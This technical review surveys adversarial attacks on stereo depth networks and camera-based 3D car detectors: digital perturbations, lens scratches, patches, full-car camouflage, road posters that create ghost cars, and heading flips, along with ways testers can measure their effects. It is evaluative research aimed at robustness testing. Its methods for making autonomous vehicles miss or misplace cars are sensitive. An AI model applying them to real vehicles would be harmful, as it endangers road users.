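|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 0.42 | 2.91 | 21.51 | 48.36 | 163.69 |
| DeepPruner | 0.45 | 4.59 | 5.89 | 179.13 | 179.34 |
| CREStereo | 0.61 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 26.43 | 84.36 |

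The feature term more than tripled the error on AANet and CREStereo in the many-step attack. It barely increased the error on DeepPruner, where the ordinary loss had already pushed nearly every pixel to the limit. CREStereo, which estimates disparity coarsely and then refines it, was the most robust, but the many-step attack with the feature term still left 93.68% of its pixels outside the D1 limit.

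A mean error of 180 pixels puts the whole scene about 2 m in front of the cameras, and a detector given such input would probably miss the cars rather than misplace them. Smaller attack budgets, which leave the scene mostly intact, would be more useful for studying displaced cars.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the networks with a perturbation made without any stereo network. They computed the feature term on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and added the result to the stereo images. The D1 error on AANet and DeepPruner rose by about 500%, from about 1.1% to under 7%, and the mean error reached roughly one pixel. That is a mild effect as measured by D1, but a one-pixel error on a car beyond about 16 m would make the car fail the IoU test.

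Targeting the early layers usually did the most damage in both kinds of attack. The early layers of different networks detect similar things, such as edges, which would also explain why an image classifier can substitute for a stereo network.

### Can such a perturbation exist outside a computer?

Cheng and colleagues object that separate perturbations for the left and right images are physically unrealistic, because a point on a real car has nearly the same colour in both views. Their attack adds the same change to both views of each point, shifted by the true disparity, and leaves points that only one camera sees unchanged. The leading networks they tested still failed, so the weakness doesn't depend on colour differences between the two views.

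The objection applies to objects in the scene but not to tampering with a camera. Berger and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a universal pattern on a filter in front of the lens, though they did not build one. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that a much cruder change to one camera can be enough. They engraved a small scratch in front of only one lens of a commercial stereo camera. A bright light turned the scratch into a streak in that lens's image, and in that region the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 m away when the real surface was 21 m away.

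This is a single demonstration with one product, and the attack works only when a suitable light shines on the scratch. But it shows that a clean second view doesn't always expose a fault in the first.

### Networks since 2024

The attacks described so far mostly target networks from 2018 to 2022. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested nine networks, including Mocha and MonSter. MonSter adds a single-image depth model to the stereo matching. They placed a patch covering 9.4% of the image consistently in both views and counted the D1 error only inside the patch, so their figures are not comparable with those for whole images.

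They first optimised the patch's pixels against one stage of the network at a time. One objective made the left and right features differ, much as Wang and colleagues had done. Two pushed the candidate disparities towards several competing peaks, and the last maximised the final error. All four worked against the network they were computed for. Attacks on the later stages were generally stronger, which differs from the finding that early layers are the most sensitive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later stages partly repair early damage, which would matter more when the attacker controls only a small area.

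These patches rarely worked on other networks. Of the 72 combinations of source and target network, the D1 error stayed below 10% in 61 for the feature attack, 66 for the attack on the initial matching scores, and all 72 for the other two attacks. *DepthVanish*, another study from 2025, found that perturbations from the earlier digital attacks had little effect when used as patches.

Simple repeating patterns did much better. Liu and colleagues searched about 44,000 combinations of shape, colour and texture, using only the networks' outputs. The best patterns had many holes, sharp edges and identical blocks, so several matches fit equally well. Every network had a pattern that made it wrong on at least 62% of the patch's pixels. Mocha was the worst affected, at 90%, and MonSter reached 75%, so the newer designs had no clear advantage.

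In *DispBench*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) found something similar for ordinary disturbances. STTR, a transformer-based network, was more accurate than two older convolutional networks on clean images but less accurate in simulated snow, frost and fog, so accuracy on clean images is evidently a poor guide to robustness.

The largest gap in the research concerns stereo foundation models, which are networks meant to work in new surroundings without further training. *FoundationStereo* (2025) claims strong results across many kinds of scenes, and *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) describes how recent models gain much of this ability by building in a depth model for single images. Work on these models uses "robustness" to mean coping with unfamiliar scenes, not attacks. How they respond to FGSM, PGD or the feature attack is an open question.

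*PromptStereo* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo gives extreme and unstable disparities along the image borders and remains weak on reflective and transparent surfaces. Both weaknesses may matter for cars, which have windows and shiny paint and often cross the image border when passing. FoundationStereo's built-in depth model might steady the matching in blank areas, where small perturbations work best, but it also gives the attacker a second network to mislead. MonSter has such a model too, and its result under patch attacks suggests that the extra information does not guarantee robustness.

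### From the disparity map to the box

Whether these attacks move a detector's boxes depends on how the detector gets its depth. StereoDETR reads a car's depth at a single point, so an error there should pass almost fully into the box. DSGN's later layers may absorb more of the error, as they did with depth errors on clean images. Stereo R-CNN has no disparity network, so an attack that ruins PSMNet's output might not affect it.

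He and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of depth maps and boxes, though for single cameras. In simulation on nuScenes images, their scratches shifted the estimated distance of target vehicles by up to 36% in three depth models and up to 8.5% in three 3D detectors. They attribute the detectors' smaller shift to their focus on whole objects and their learned expectations about car size.

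An error of 8.5% is still 1.7 m at 20 m, more than twice what the IoU test allows for a car seen from behind. By day, the scratches also made the detectors miss 5% to 8% of the vehicles they had found on clean images. The depth models and detectors differed in design and training, and each scratch was optimised for its own target, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the detection layers. Stereo detectors may reduce the distance error less, because they rely more on matching and less on the expected size of a car.

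Other results cover only part of the path from disparity errors to displaced boxes. The collapse of AP3D in attacked stereo detectors is consistent with large depth errors, but these results include no distances. Localisation attacks on BEV detectors move boxes without involving disparity. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which uses a painted car to attack stereo depth, reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning downstream rather than box displacements.

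A tester can measure how much of a disparity error reaches the box position in any detector that outputs a depth map, such as DSGN or StereoDETR. The tester attacks only the matching layers, for instance with the feature term of Wang and colleagues, and takes the median disparity error over the pixels of each car. The exact formula for ΔZ then predicts how far the box should move. If the disparity of a car at 20 m is 2 pixels too large, the formula predicts a box 1.9 m nearer. If the box moves by only 0.6 m, the later layers have corrected about two thirds of the error.

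The tester should then attack the box position directly and recheck the depth map. If the boxes move while the map stays accurate, the weakness is in the layers after the stereo matching, and a more robust stereo network would not fix it.

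## Errors in heading

A car in the next lane that points straight ahead will probably stay there, while one turned 10 degrees towards the detector's lane may be about to cut in. Software that predicts how other cars will move uses the heading to tell these cases apart, so a box with the right position but the wrong heading can still cause a wrong prediction.

### Viewpoint and viewing ray

A cropped picture of a car shows only the viewpoint angle α, so a detector has to add the angle of the viewing ray, the line from the camera to the car, to get the heading θ:

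θ = α + arctan(x/z).

Stereo R-CNN uses this split. *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry* (Mousavian, Anguelov and colleagues, 2016) applies it to single images, and newer single-camera detectors such as *MonoLite3D* (2025) still use it.

The ray angle follows from the car's column in the image, because x/z = (u − c)/f, and depth cancels out. A stereo-matching error that moves the whole car along its ray therefore doesn't change its predicted heading. *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) shows a typical depth error, in which the predicted box fits the car tightly in the image but is at the wrong distance.

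To change the ray angle, an attacker has to shift the car's detected box in the image. Near the image centre, a shift of one pixel changes the angle by 0.08 degrees, so an error of 10 degrees would take a shift of about 127 pixels. That is more than twice the width of a car seen from behind at 20 m, and the box would no longer match the car. Heading errors must therefore come mainly from α and from the keypoints that refine it.

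Depth can still affect the heading in detectors that don't simply add two angles. Stereo R-CNN solves for position and heading together, then searches for the depth and solves again with that depth fixed. If that depth is 5% too large, a box of the predicted size looks too small in the image, and the solver turns it to fill the detected rectangle. For a car 4.0 m long and 1.6 m wide, a rough calculation that ignores perspective gives a turn of at most about 5 degrees.

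DSGN estimates the heading from a top-down map of the scene. If an attack causes different depth errors at the two ends of a car, the car appears rotated on that map. For a car crossing the road 20 m away, a disparity half a pixel too small at one end and half a pixel too large at the other rotates the line between the ends by about 14 degrees. The ends are 144 pixels apart in the image, so an attacker could perturb them separately. Published results for attacks on stereo matching are averages over all car pixels, which can't reveal errors of this kind.

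### How the network encodes the viewpoint

Li and colleagues train Stereo R-CNN to output the sine and cosine of α instead of the angle itself, which avoids the jump between 180 and −180 degrees. The two values form a vector, and the detector takes its direction as α.

When a network outputs heading as a cosine and a sine, the two values form an arrow that should have a length of 1, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If the network can't tell whether it sees the front or the back of a car, a compromise between the two opposite arrows has a length close to zero. An output of (0.1, 0) means an angle of 0 degrees, but an attack that lowers the cosine by 0.2 changes it to (−0.1, 0), which means 180 degrees. The same change to an output of (1, 0) doesn't affect the angle. Testers can therefore record the arrow's length on clean images to find the cars whose headings are probably easiest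 to flip.

Mousavian and colleagues avoid such compromises by dividing the circle into overlapping sectors, or bins. The network first chooses a bin and then estimates the angle within it. On KITTI, the average AOS heading weight of the detected cars rose from 0.89 with one bin to 0.98 with two.

In *SoK*, Tu, Peng and colleagues (2021) found the reverse on cropped KITTI cars. The sine and cosine pair scored 94.8%, the raw angle 90.5% and two bins only 83.3%. They removed the overlap between bins because their network wouldn't train properly with it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies used clean images, so it is unclear which encoding resists attacks better. With bins, an attacker can flip a car's predicted heading by raising the wrong bin's score above the right one's, much as in an attack on a class label.

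### What the corner keypoint adds

To find the corner keypoint, Stereo R-CNN scores each of the box's four bottom corners at 28 columns across the car and picks the corner and column with the highest of these 112 scores.

The corner's image column determines small turns. For a car at 20 m whose long axis is at 60 degrees to the line of sight, the flank covers about 125 pixels and the rear about 29. If an attack moves the corner between them by five pixels so that the flank looks wider, the solver turns the box by about 4 degrees, ignoring perspective. For a car turned only 10 degrees from the line of sight, the same shift turns the box by less than 1 degree, because the total width of the rectangle already limits the heading tightly.

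Choosing the wrong corner can cause a much larger error. If the network mistakes the rear left corner for the front right one, the box turns by 180 degrees. The solver can't detect this, because the reversed box has its edges and corners in the same places and fits all seven measurements equally well. An attacker who wants to reverse a car's heading would target the network's choice of corner, together with the viewpoint angle that the solver uses when no corner is visible.

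Li and colleagues' test without the keypoint suggests that the keypoint mostly makes the box more precise. For easy cars, removing it lowered APBEV only from 87.13 to 87.10 at an IoU of 0.5, but from 68.50 to 59.45 at 0.7. The viewpoint angle alone was evidently enough for a roughly correct box.

### Small turns and flips

The network uses different parts of the image to detect small turns and front-to-back flips. When a car turns by a few degrees, its flank takes up a different share of its width in the image, and the corner between flank and rear moves. These changes appear along long edges. A flip leaves the box's outline unchanged, so the network has to rely on details such as headlights, tail lights, mirrors and the slope of the windscreen.

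To find which parts of a car affect its estimated heading, Mousavian and colleagues slid a small grey patch across the image and recorded how much the estimate changed. Covering the tyres, lights and side mirrors changed it most. Lights and mirrors probably help to distinguish front from back, and the apparent shape of the wheels probably helps to detect small differences in heading, but the experiment didn't separate front-back flips from small errors. A tester could separate them by confining an adversarial perturbation to the lights, then to the wheels, and counting both kinds of error each time.

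Some researchers treat the front-to-back decision separately. *Amplifying the Anterior-Posterior Difference via Data Enhancement* (2020) proposes a pretraining method for single-camera networks that is meant to sharpen the contrast between front and rear. *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models* (2020) adds an output that estimates the probability that the predicted heading is backwards. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the software reverses the heading. This second method is for laser-based detectors, where flips are a particular problem for stationary objects because earlier scans give little evidence of their direction.

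### What the published stereo scores can reveal

Sun and colleagues give AOS and AP2D for Stereo R-CNN under attack. The ratio R of AOS to AP2D is roughly the average heading weight of the cars that the detector still finds. If every car had the same heading error, the error would be

Δθ = arccos(2R − 1),

a conversion that Mousavian and colleagues also use. If instead some cars were exactly reversed and all others exactly right, the share of reversed cars would be 1 − R. The table applies both readings to cars of moderate difficulty.

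| Attack | AOS / AP2D | Error if all cars turn equally | Flips if all other headings are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 15.5° | 1.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 0.969 | 20.2° | 3.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 0.956 | 24.2° | 4.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.7 | 0.951 | 25.6° | 4.9% |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 0.933 | 30.0° | 6.7% |

Under the strongest attack, the typical heading error may therefore have doubled from about 15 to 30 degrees, or the share of flips may have risen from about 2% to 7%. The scores are also consistent with a mixture of the two, since a 20-degree error on every car plus about 4% flips gives the same ratio of 0.933.

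These figures are approximate. KITTI's program averages AOS and AP2D separately over its recall positions, which gives confident detections more weight. The conversion behaves like a root-mean-square, so a few large errors can dominate the result. The attacked ratio also covers fewer cars than the clean one, since AP2D more than halved, and the cars that disappeared may have had the worst headings.

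The clean scores favour the second reading for unattacked images. A box turned by 15.5 degrees has a ground-plane IoU of 0.71 even when its position is perfect, so a small position error would push it below 0.7. Yet Stereo R-CNN reached an APBEV of 46.84 for moderate cars, about half its AP2D, so roughly half of the cars it found met this threshold. Most of those must have had heading errors well below 15 degrees, and a small number of large errors probably pulled the average down. Under PGD at ε = 2, almost no boxes met the threshold, so the same argument can't be applied to the attacked headings.

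The data may also be unreliable. In Sun and colleagues' results for retrained detectors, several AOS values are higher than the corresponding AP2D, which is impossible by definition. In one case, AOS is 74.83 and AP2D is 72.64, a ratio of 1.03. An error of 0.03 in the ratio would be more than half of the change from 0.982 to 0.933. The ratios for the original detector look more reliable, since they fall steadily as the attack gets stronger.

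Rerunning the attack and plotting a histogram of the heading errors would show whether they are flips or smaller turns. Another check is to replace each predicted heading with the true one and recompute APBEV. Any gain would come from correcting the smaller turns, because a flipped box already has the same footprint as a correct one.

### Evidence from laser-based detectors

Chandorkar and colleagues found in July 2026 that their attacks disturbed heading more than position or size in the boxes that laser-based detectors still got right on nuScenes. They tested PointPillars, PillarNeSt, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D. Of the five attacks, one added laser points, one removed them, one shifted them, one disrupted the detector's internal features, and one searched for a perturbation without access to the model.

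Removing points from the scans lowered FocalFormer3D's AP for cars by 20.6% and its average confidence by only 2.5%, but the remaining boxes were badly misaligned in heading. Disrupting the internal features of CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lowered their AP for cars by 16.6% and 17.5%, respectively, and their average confidence by 25.7% and 37.1%, but the remaining boxes stayed comparatively accurate.

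The study presents the heading errors in a chart. These can't be compared directly with the position errors, because heading is measured as an angle and position in metres. If the study matched boxes by nuScenes' 2 m rule, position errors couldn't exceed 2 m, while heading errors could reach 180°.

The ranking probably does not carry over to cameras. A laser scanner measures distance directly, so a few displaced points may hardly move a car's centre, but the heading has to come from a sparse outline in which front and back look much alike. A stereo detector has to infer distance, and at 20 m an error of two thirds of a pixel is enough to fail the IoU test. Its boxes are therefore probably weaker in position than in heading. Cameras also see lights and windscreens, which should make flips rarer on clean images, but an attacker who can change pixel colours can alter those details.

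Few camera studies report heading errors separately. Xie and colleagues list orientation errors of 0.82 to 1.03 radians (47 to 59 degrees) for five detectors under AutoPGD, but these figures are averages over nine object classes and probably include the value of 1 that nuScenes assigns when recall is too low. No study has yet measured heading flips and small heading errors for cars alone on a stereo detector.

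### From a wrong heading to a wrong path

The simplest way to predict where a car will go is to assume that it keeps its speed and direction. *Visual Perception System for Autonomous Driving* (2023), for example, describes a lightweight predictor that starts from the direction in which the vehicle points. With such a method, a heading error of Δθ puts a car travelling at speed v off course after time t by

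v · t · sin Δθ.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 27.8 m in two seconds. If its heading is 10 degrees wrong, the predicted position is 4.8 m to the side, more than the width of a typical 3.5 m lane. A predicted car that is 1.6 m wide and starts in the middle of the lane begins to cross the lane marking after 0.4 seconds. A heading error of 2 degrees puts the predicted position 1.0 m to the side after two seconds. If the heading is reversed, the predicted car is 27.8 m behind its starting point instead of 27.8 m ahead, a difference of almost 56 m. The displacement caused by a heading error grows with time, whereas a fixed position error of one metre stays at one metre.

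Modern predictors use more information. DeMo++, a transformer-based model, takes five seconds of each vehicle's positions, speeds and headings, together with the road layout and the other traffic, and outputs six possible paths for the next six seconds. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) added random errors to these inputs on the Argoverse 2 dataset. The errors grew with distance. At 50 m, their standard deviation was 5 cm in position and 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, in heading. For vehicles out of sight, whose positions would arrive by radio from other road users, the standard deviation of the position errors was up to 2 m. Prediction errors grew by a factor of 1.3 at the lowest noise level and 3.9 at the highest.

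DeMo++ is evidently sensitive to its inputs, perhaps partly because researchers clean the recordings in such datasets before training on them. But Salehi and colleagues changed position, speed and heading together, and the large radio errors affected position only, so the factor of 3.9 can't be attributed to heading. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) extends the comparison to five predictors but again disturbs all three quantities together. To isolate heading, a tester would keep the true positions and speeds and change only the headings, once by a few degrees and once by half a turn.

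### How tracking limits the damage

A tracker combines each new heading of a car with earlier ones. If it gives the newest measurement a weight of 0.2, a single heading that is 10 degrees wrong shifts the estimate by only 2 degrees, and the sideways error after two seconds drops from 4.8 m to 1.0 m. The tracker can also reject a measurement that reverses the heading, because no car turns around in a tenth of a second.

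The car's movement gives a second estimate of its direction. At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between frames. If the detector puts it 20 cm too far left in one frame and 20 cm too far right in the next, the estimated direction is wrong by 16 degrees. If the two positions are half a second apart, the car has moved 6.9 m between them, and the same position errors make the estimate wrong by about 3 degrees.

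This works less well for crossing cars seen by a stereo detector, because the largest position errors lie along the line of sight, at right angles to the car's path. Depth errors of 0.7 m in opposite directions at the start and end of the half second give a heading error of 11 degrees. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with short, noisy position histories and suggests using the shape of the detected box as well. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) warns that a noisy tracker can even hinder the predictor that depends on it.

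Averaging over frames removes errors that vary from frame to frame, but not an attack that turns the car's reported heading 10 degrees the same way in every frame. The car's movement can still reveal such an attack. A car hardly slides sideways in normal driving, so a heading that stays 10 degrees away from the direction of travel is suspicious. To hide the mismatch at 50 km/h, the attacker would also have to move the reported position sideways by 24 cm per frame. For a car 20 m ahead, that is almost 9 pixels per frame, and after one second the box would be well clear of the car in the image. Parked cars and cars that have just come into view have no observed movement to compare with the heading, so the software has to rely on the detector's heading.

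## Testing with patches, painted vehicles and objects

A pattern on a real surface stays in view while a vehicle is near it, so it can cause the same error in many consecutive frames, which a tracker can't remove by averaging. It is also harder to design than a digital perturbation, because the attacker controls only the surface's colours, while the pixel values depend on the camera, the light and the viewing position as well.

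### What a pattern on a surface has to survive

A pattern appears smaller in the image the farther it is from the camera. Suppose a poster 4 m long lies on the road in front of a camera with KITTI's focal length, mounted 1.65 m above the ground. The poster covers about 62 rows of the image when its centre is 9 m ahead. At 20 m it covers 12, and most of its detail has blurred together.

The viewing angle changes how a patch or texture appears to the camera. A patch on a car's rear door is invisible from behind and looks narrower from an oblique angle. A texture over the whole body is visible from every direction, but each camera sees a different part of it.

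Lighting and printing change a pattern's colours. Shade can alter a mid-grey pixel by more than a whole-image perturbation limit of 4 allows. Faint perturbations are therefore unlikely to work on a road, so physical patterns are usually strong and visible. Printers also can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Designers allow for these changes by optimising one pattern over many positions and light levels at once.

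### One surface, two cameras

Unlike a digital attack, a painted surface can't perturb the two stereo images independently. Both cameras see nearly the same colours, so the surface always matches well at its true disparity. To mislead the detector, the pattern has to either create a second match that looks at least as good, as a repeating pattern does, or confuse the layers that interpret the matches.

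The shift between the two views, called disparity, must also be right at every point. For a car in the next lane whose side runs from 8 m to 12 m away, the disparity on KITTI is 48.6 pixels at the near end and 32.4 at the far end. If a test copies the side's texture from one image to the other with a single shift midway between these values, it is wrong by about 8 pixels at both ends, and no real car could produce that pair of images.

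### Pasted images, simulators and real trials

The easiest test is to draw the pattern into recorded photographs, using the camera's calibration to get its size and perspective right. The streets, traffic and labels are real, but the pattern's shading, reflections and blur are missing or approximate.

A simulator renders the pattern together with the rest of the scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) rendered its patches inside CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The evaluation set-up it built on, from a US defence research programme, only pasted patches into finished images. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) recommends simulators because real trials are expensive, laborious and hard to reproduce. Testers can also change one condition in a simulator while holding the others fixed. *PADetBench* (2024)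 uses this to compare attacks under identical conditions, with a clean version and a random-noise version of each scene as controls.

Simulated images look unfamiliar to a detector trained on photographs. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues tested BEVFormer-base, a multi-camera detector, on a normally painted car in CARLA. Its AP, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.309 to 0.618 after brief extra training on 500 simulated samples. Their main simulated results therefore come from an adapted detector rather than the one that nuScenes users download.

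Only real trials include the effects of the actual printer, sunlight and lens, but they are small and cannot be repeated exactly. In a stereo-matching trial, Liu and colleagues drove a small vehicle with two cameras 0.3 m apart towards a pair of patches, from 10 m away to 2 m, and recorded about 144 stereo pairs per test. They then swapped the patches and drove again to control for position. The vehicle had no laser scanner, so the reference disparities were estimates. The 144 pairs are also successive views of one scene, so they carry much less information than 144 separate encounters would. *DepthVanish* reports a printed patch that works against the network RAFT-Stereo and Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

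### A car that blends into its background

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, by Zhao, Huai and colleagues, is the most relevant of the larger stereo studies. Earlier attacks on depth estimation tried to make a car look infinitely far away, which leaves its outline visible in the depth map. Zhao and colleagues designed a texture for the whole car that makes each part appear as far away as its surroundings. They treated the upper and lower parts separately because the road beside the wheels is nearly as close as the car, while the scene behind the roof may be much farther away.

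The score was the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth still differed clearly from the background. In CARLA, with the car 3 to 30 m away and facing in all directions, this share was 57% to 79% for a normally painted car across five stereo networks. Two earlier patch attacks reduced it to 41% to 61%, and the new texture reduced it to 6% to 8%. The texture worked about equally well for every orientation of the car and slightly less well at longer range, with a share of 5.8% at 3 to 9 m and 8.4% at 15 to 20 m. A texture made for the network PSMNet also worked on two others, with a share of 8.7% on GA-Net and 12.8% on RAFT-Stereo.

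When Zhao and colleagues optimised the texture with the correct viewpoint for each camera, 5.8% of the car's pixels still stood out. In an ablation that used the left camera's viewpoint for both images, 66.5% did, almost as many as the 68.5% left by a texture made with neither the stereo geometry nor the blending objective. A pattern optimised without the difference between the two views can therefore be useless on a real stereo camera.

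A pixel counts as standing out if its value differs from the background's by more than 20, but the unit isn't stated, so the scores can't be converted to metres. The values are probably disparities, because larger values mean nearer points in the formula for a second attack, which makes a car look closer than it is.

Zhao and colleagues also connected the depth estimates to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation. The vehicle Apollo controlled hit the textured car in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 4% to 17% for the earlier patches and none for normal paint. Apollo received the detections after a step that fuses several sources, so these rates depend on both that step and the stereo network.

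The physical trial used a 3D-printed sedan at 1:30 scale. Two phones took 300 stereo pairs at midday and sunset, from different angles and distances. With plain paint, 40% to 56% of pixels stood out, compared with 7% to 10% with the texture. This is good evidence that the pattern still works when printed and seen in natural light, but weaker evidence that it would work on a full-size car, which has real glass and glossy paint. At 1:30, the distance between KITTI's cameras would be 1.8 cm, and two phones side by side can hardly be that close together, so the disparities were probably not those of a real car seen from the road.

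Zhao and colleagues evaluated depth maps, not 3D boxes, so the effect on boxes depends on the detector. StereoDETR uses the second view only for depth, so it might still detect the textured car but make a position error, placing it far behind its true location.

### Posters that produce ghost cars

Wang and colleagues designed their AdvRoad posters to make a detector report a nonexistent vehicle where the poster lies. The posters lie flat on the road, measure 2 m by 4 m and resemble asphalt. The main tests pasted them into 1,000 nuScenes frames at two places in each frame, 7 to 10 m in front of or behind the vehicle carrying the cameras.

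The tests covered three multi-camera detectors. BEVDet estimates a depth for every pixel, BEVDet4D also uses earlier frames, and BEVFormer works without per-pixel depth. Each was tested with two image-processing networks, ResNet50 and Swin. An attack succeeded if the detector placed a box scoring above 0.1 close enough to the centre of the poster. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Detector | Random poster, within 2 m | Photo of a real vehicle, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m |
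|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 23.3 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 28.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 17.7 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 8.2 |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 8.9 |

The rate was 1.2% to 1.5% with no poster, because the box of a real vehicle sometimes lies within 2 m of the chosen spot. A flat photograph of a vehicle fooled one version of BEVDet4D almost as often as the adversarial poster did, so part of the problem is that these detectors can mistake an ordinary picture of a vehicle for a real one.

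Making a poster resemble asphalt reduces its success rate. On BEVDet with ResNet50, AdvRoad reached 62.6%, compared with 91.0% for an earlier poster with unrestricted colours. AdvRoad's rate fell to 23.4% when the posters were not adapted to each test image. Against detectors other than the one used to design them, the posters reached 25.5% when both detectors belonged to the BEVDet family and shared the same image network. Posters designed on BEVFormer did much worse against the BEVDet family, with rates as low as 2.4%, barely above the rate without a poster. On KITTI, where Wang and colleagues attacked only BEVDet, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 m. Closer posters can extend beyond the edge of the image, and more distant ones cover too few pixels.

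For the real-world trial, Wang and colleagues recorded their own scenes with a front camera, trained a detector on them and printed one poster on banner fabric. They counted the following successes, presumably in video frames.

| Condition | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit area | 170 of 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 | 40.2% |
| Shaded area | 78 of 276 | 28.3% |
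| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5% |

Together that is 500 of 1,378, or 36%. Lighting mattered more than damage to the poster, and Wang and colleagues found that wrinkles and partial covering mostly moved the ghost without removing it. They did not test at night or in rain, when they expect the posters to work poorly. This is the best documented of the four trials, but it used one poster and one detector that the attackers had trained themselves, so it can't show how well the poster would work against someone else's car.

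These detectors judge depth mainly from appearance. Stereo images provide direct evidence against a ghost car from a road poster. Seen from a height of 1.65 m, a car 1.5 m high with its rear 7 m away would fill about 155 rows of a KITTI image. A poster lying on the road from 7 to 11 m away covers only the lowest 62 of those rows. In the other 93, both images show the road and traffic farther ahead, at disparities that don't fit a car at 7 m. No test with road posters has shown whether stereo detectors make enough use of this evidence, but the digital patch that made Stereo R-CNN report cars inside the patch suggests that they may not.

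### An object beside the car

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, added an object to the scene instead of painting the cars, so their attack needs no access to the cars. The object is a patterned cylinder 2 m high and 0.6 m wide, and in the main tests it stands 10 cm from the rear corner of a car. Li and colleagues inserted it into nuScenes images and used a plain grey cylinder as a control. BEVDet's mAP, the AP averaged over object classes, was 0.309 in the original scenes, 0.275 with the plain cylinders and 0.160 with the patterned ones. The plain cylinders, which only block part of the view, therefore account for about a fifth of the loss.

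Li and colleagues also removed the parts of the cylinder that other objects would hide from the camera. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, with these parts removed, the pattern made BEVDet miss 45% of the vehicles it had detected beside the plain cylinders. The figure was 61% when the cylinder was always fully visible, which can't happen in real traffic.

The next table, from the *SABER* supplement, gives AP for cars with plain and patterned cylinders at the four nuScenes matching distances.

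| Detector | Cylinder | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | plain | 0.168 | 0.416 | 0.630 | 0.748 |
| BEVDet | patterned | 0.047 | 0.192 | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| BEVDet4D | plain | 0.176 | 0.428 | 0.647 | 0.754 |
| BEVDet4D | patterned | 0.039 | 0.178 | 0.330 | 0.466 |
| BEVFormer | plain | 0.179 | 0.452 | 0.714 | 0.837 |
| BEVFormer | patterned | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.540 | 0.684 |

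In nuScenes, the distance heading each AP column is the permitted error in a box's position. Li and colleagues misread the 0.5 m column as covering vehicles within half a metre of the sensor, and so conclude that the attack is especially dangerous at close range. Comparing the columns helps separate position errors from other errors. BEVFormer kept 46% of its AP at 0.5 m and 82% at 4 m, so much of its loss at 0.5 m came from boxes that had moved by less than 4 m. BEVDet kept only 59% at 4 m, so more of its loss must come from missed cars, invented cars or lower scores.

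Two other results suggest limits on what the cylinder could do on a road. The main tests used 15 objects at once, whereas a single fully visible cylinder at a random place caused a loss of 17.5% at an IoU threshold of 0.3, and ten caused 79.3%. The loss was also smallest for nearby vehicles, which matter most for braking. It was 37% within 20 m of the cameras, 78% from 20 to 40 m and 93% beyond that.

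For the physical trial, Li and colleagues printed the pattern on a cylinder and photographed it next to parked cars. They used a single stereo camera in place of the six cameras of a BEV detector and moved it through six positions in turn, which works only if nothing in the scene moves. They report example images but no counts. In one image, the pattern clearly shifted the box of the neighbouring car. In another, it added a second car where there was only one, and when the cylinder was turned at the same spot, the detector reported it as two pedestrians instead. The effect was weaker than in the digital tests, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to the printed colours. The images show that such errors can occur with a real object, but not how often.

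### Camouflage on a full-size car

Like Zhao and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues covered an entire car in camouflage, but they targeted detectors that build a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map of the scene. The camouflage is meant to change this map at the car's location. Because many detectors build such a map, a pattern made for one may also work on others.

In CARLA, the camouflage lowered the AP of BEVFormer-base, the detector it was designed against, from 0.618 to 0.191. On four other versions of BEVFormer, AP fell from 0.514–0.750 to 0.285–0.381. The smallest version kept the highest AP, 0.381, compared with 0.404 under CNCA, an older camouflage designed against ordinary 2D detectors. All five detectors belong to one family, so the simulation is weak evidence that the camouflage transfers to different 3D detectors. The camouflage also lowered the scores of three networks that mark vehicles on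 a map without drawing boxes.

Results differ greatly between viewpoints, which averages don't show. Lyu and colleagues made 40 test samples for each of 24 combinations of distance and direction. From one direction, AP with the camouflage was 0.641 at 15 m, above the average for a normally painted car, so the camouflage apparently did nothing. At 40 m from the same direction, AP was 0.001, and the camouflage apparently hid the car almost completely.

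In the real-world trial, the largest in physical scale, Lyu and colleagues put the printed camouflage on a full-size Audi and photographed it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They collected 150 samples for each of three finishes: normal paint, CNCA and the new camouflage. The table shows what share of the detections made with normal paint disappeared with each camouflage.

| Detector | CNCA | New camouflage |
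|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used in the design) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet | 42.8% | 64.4% |
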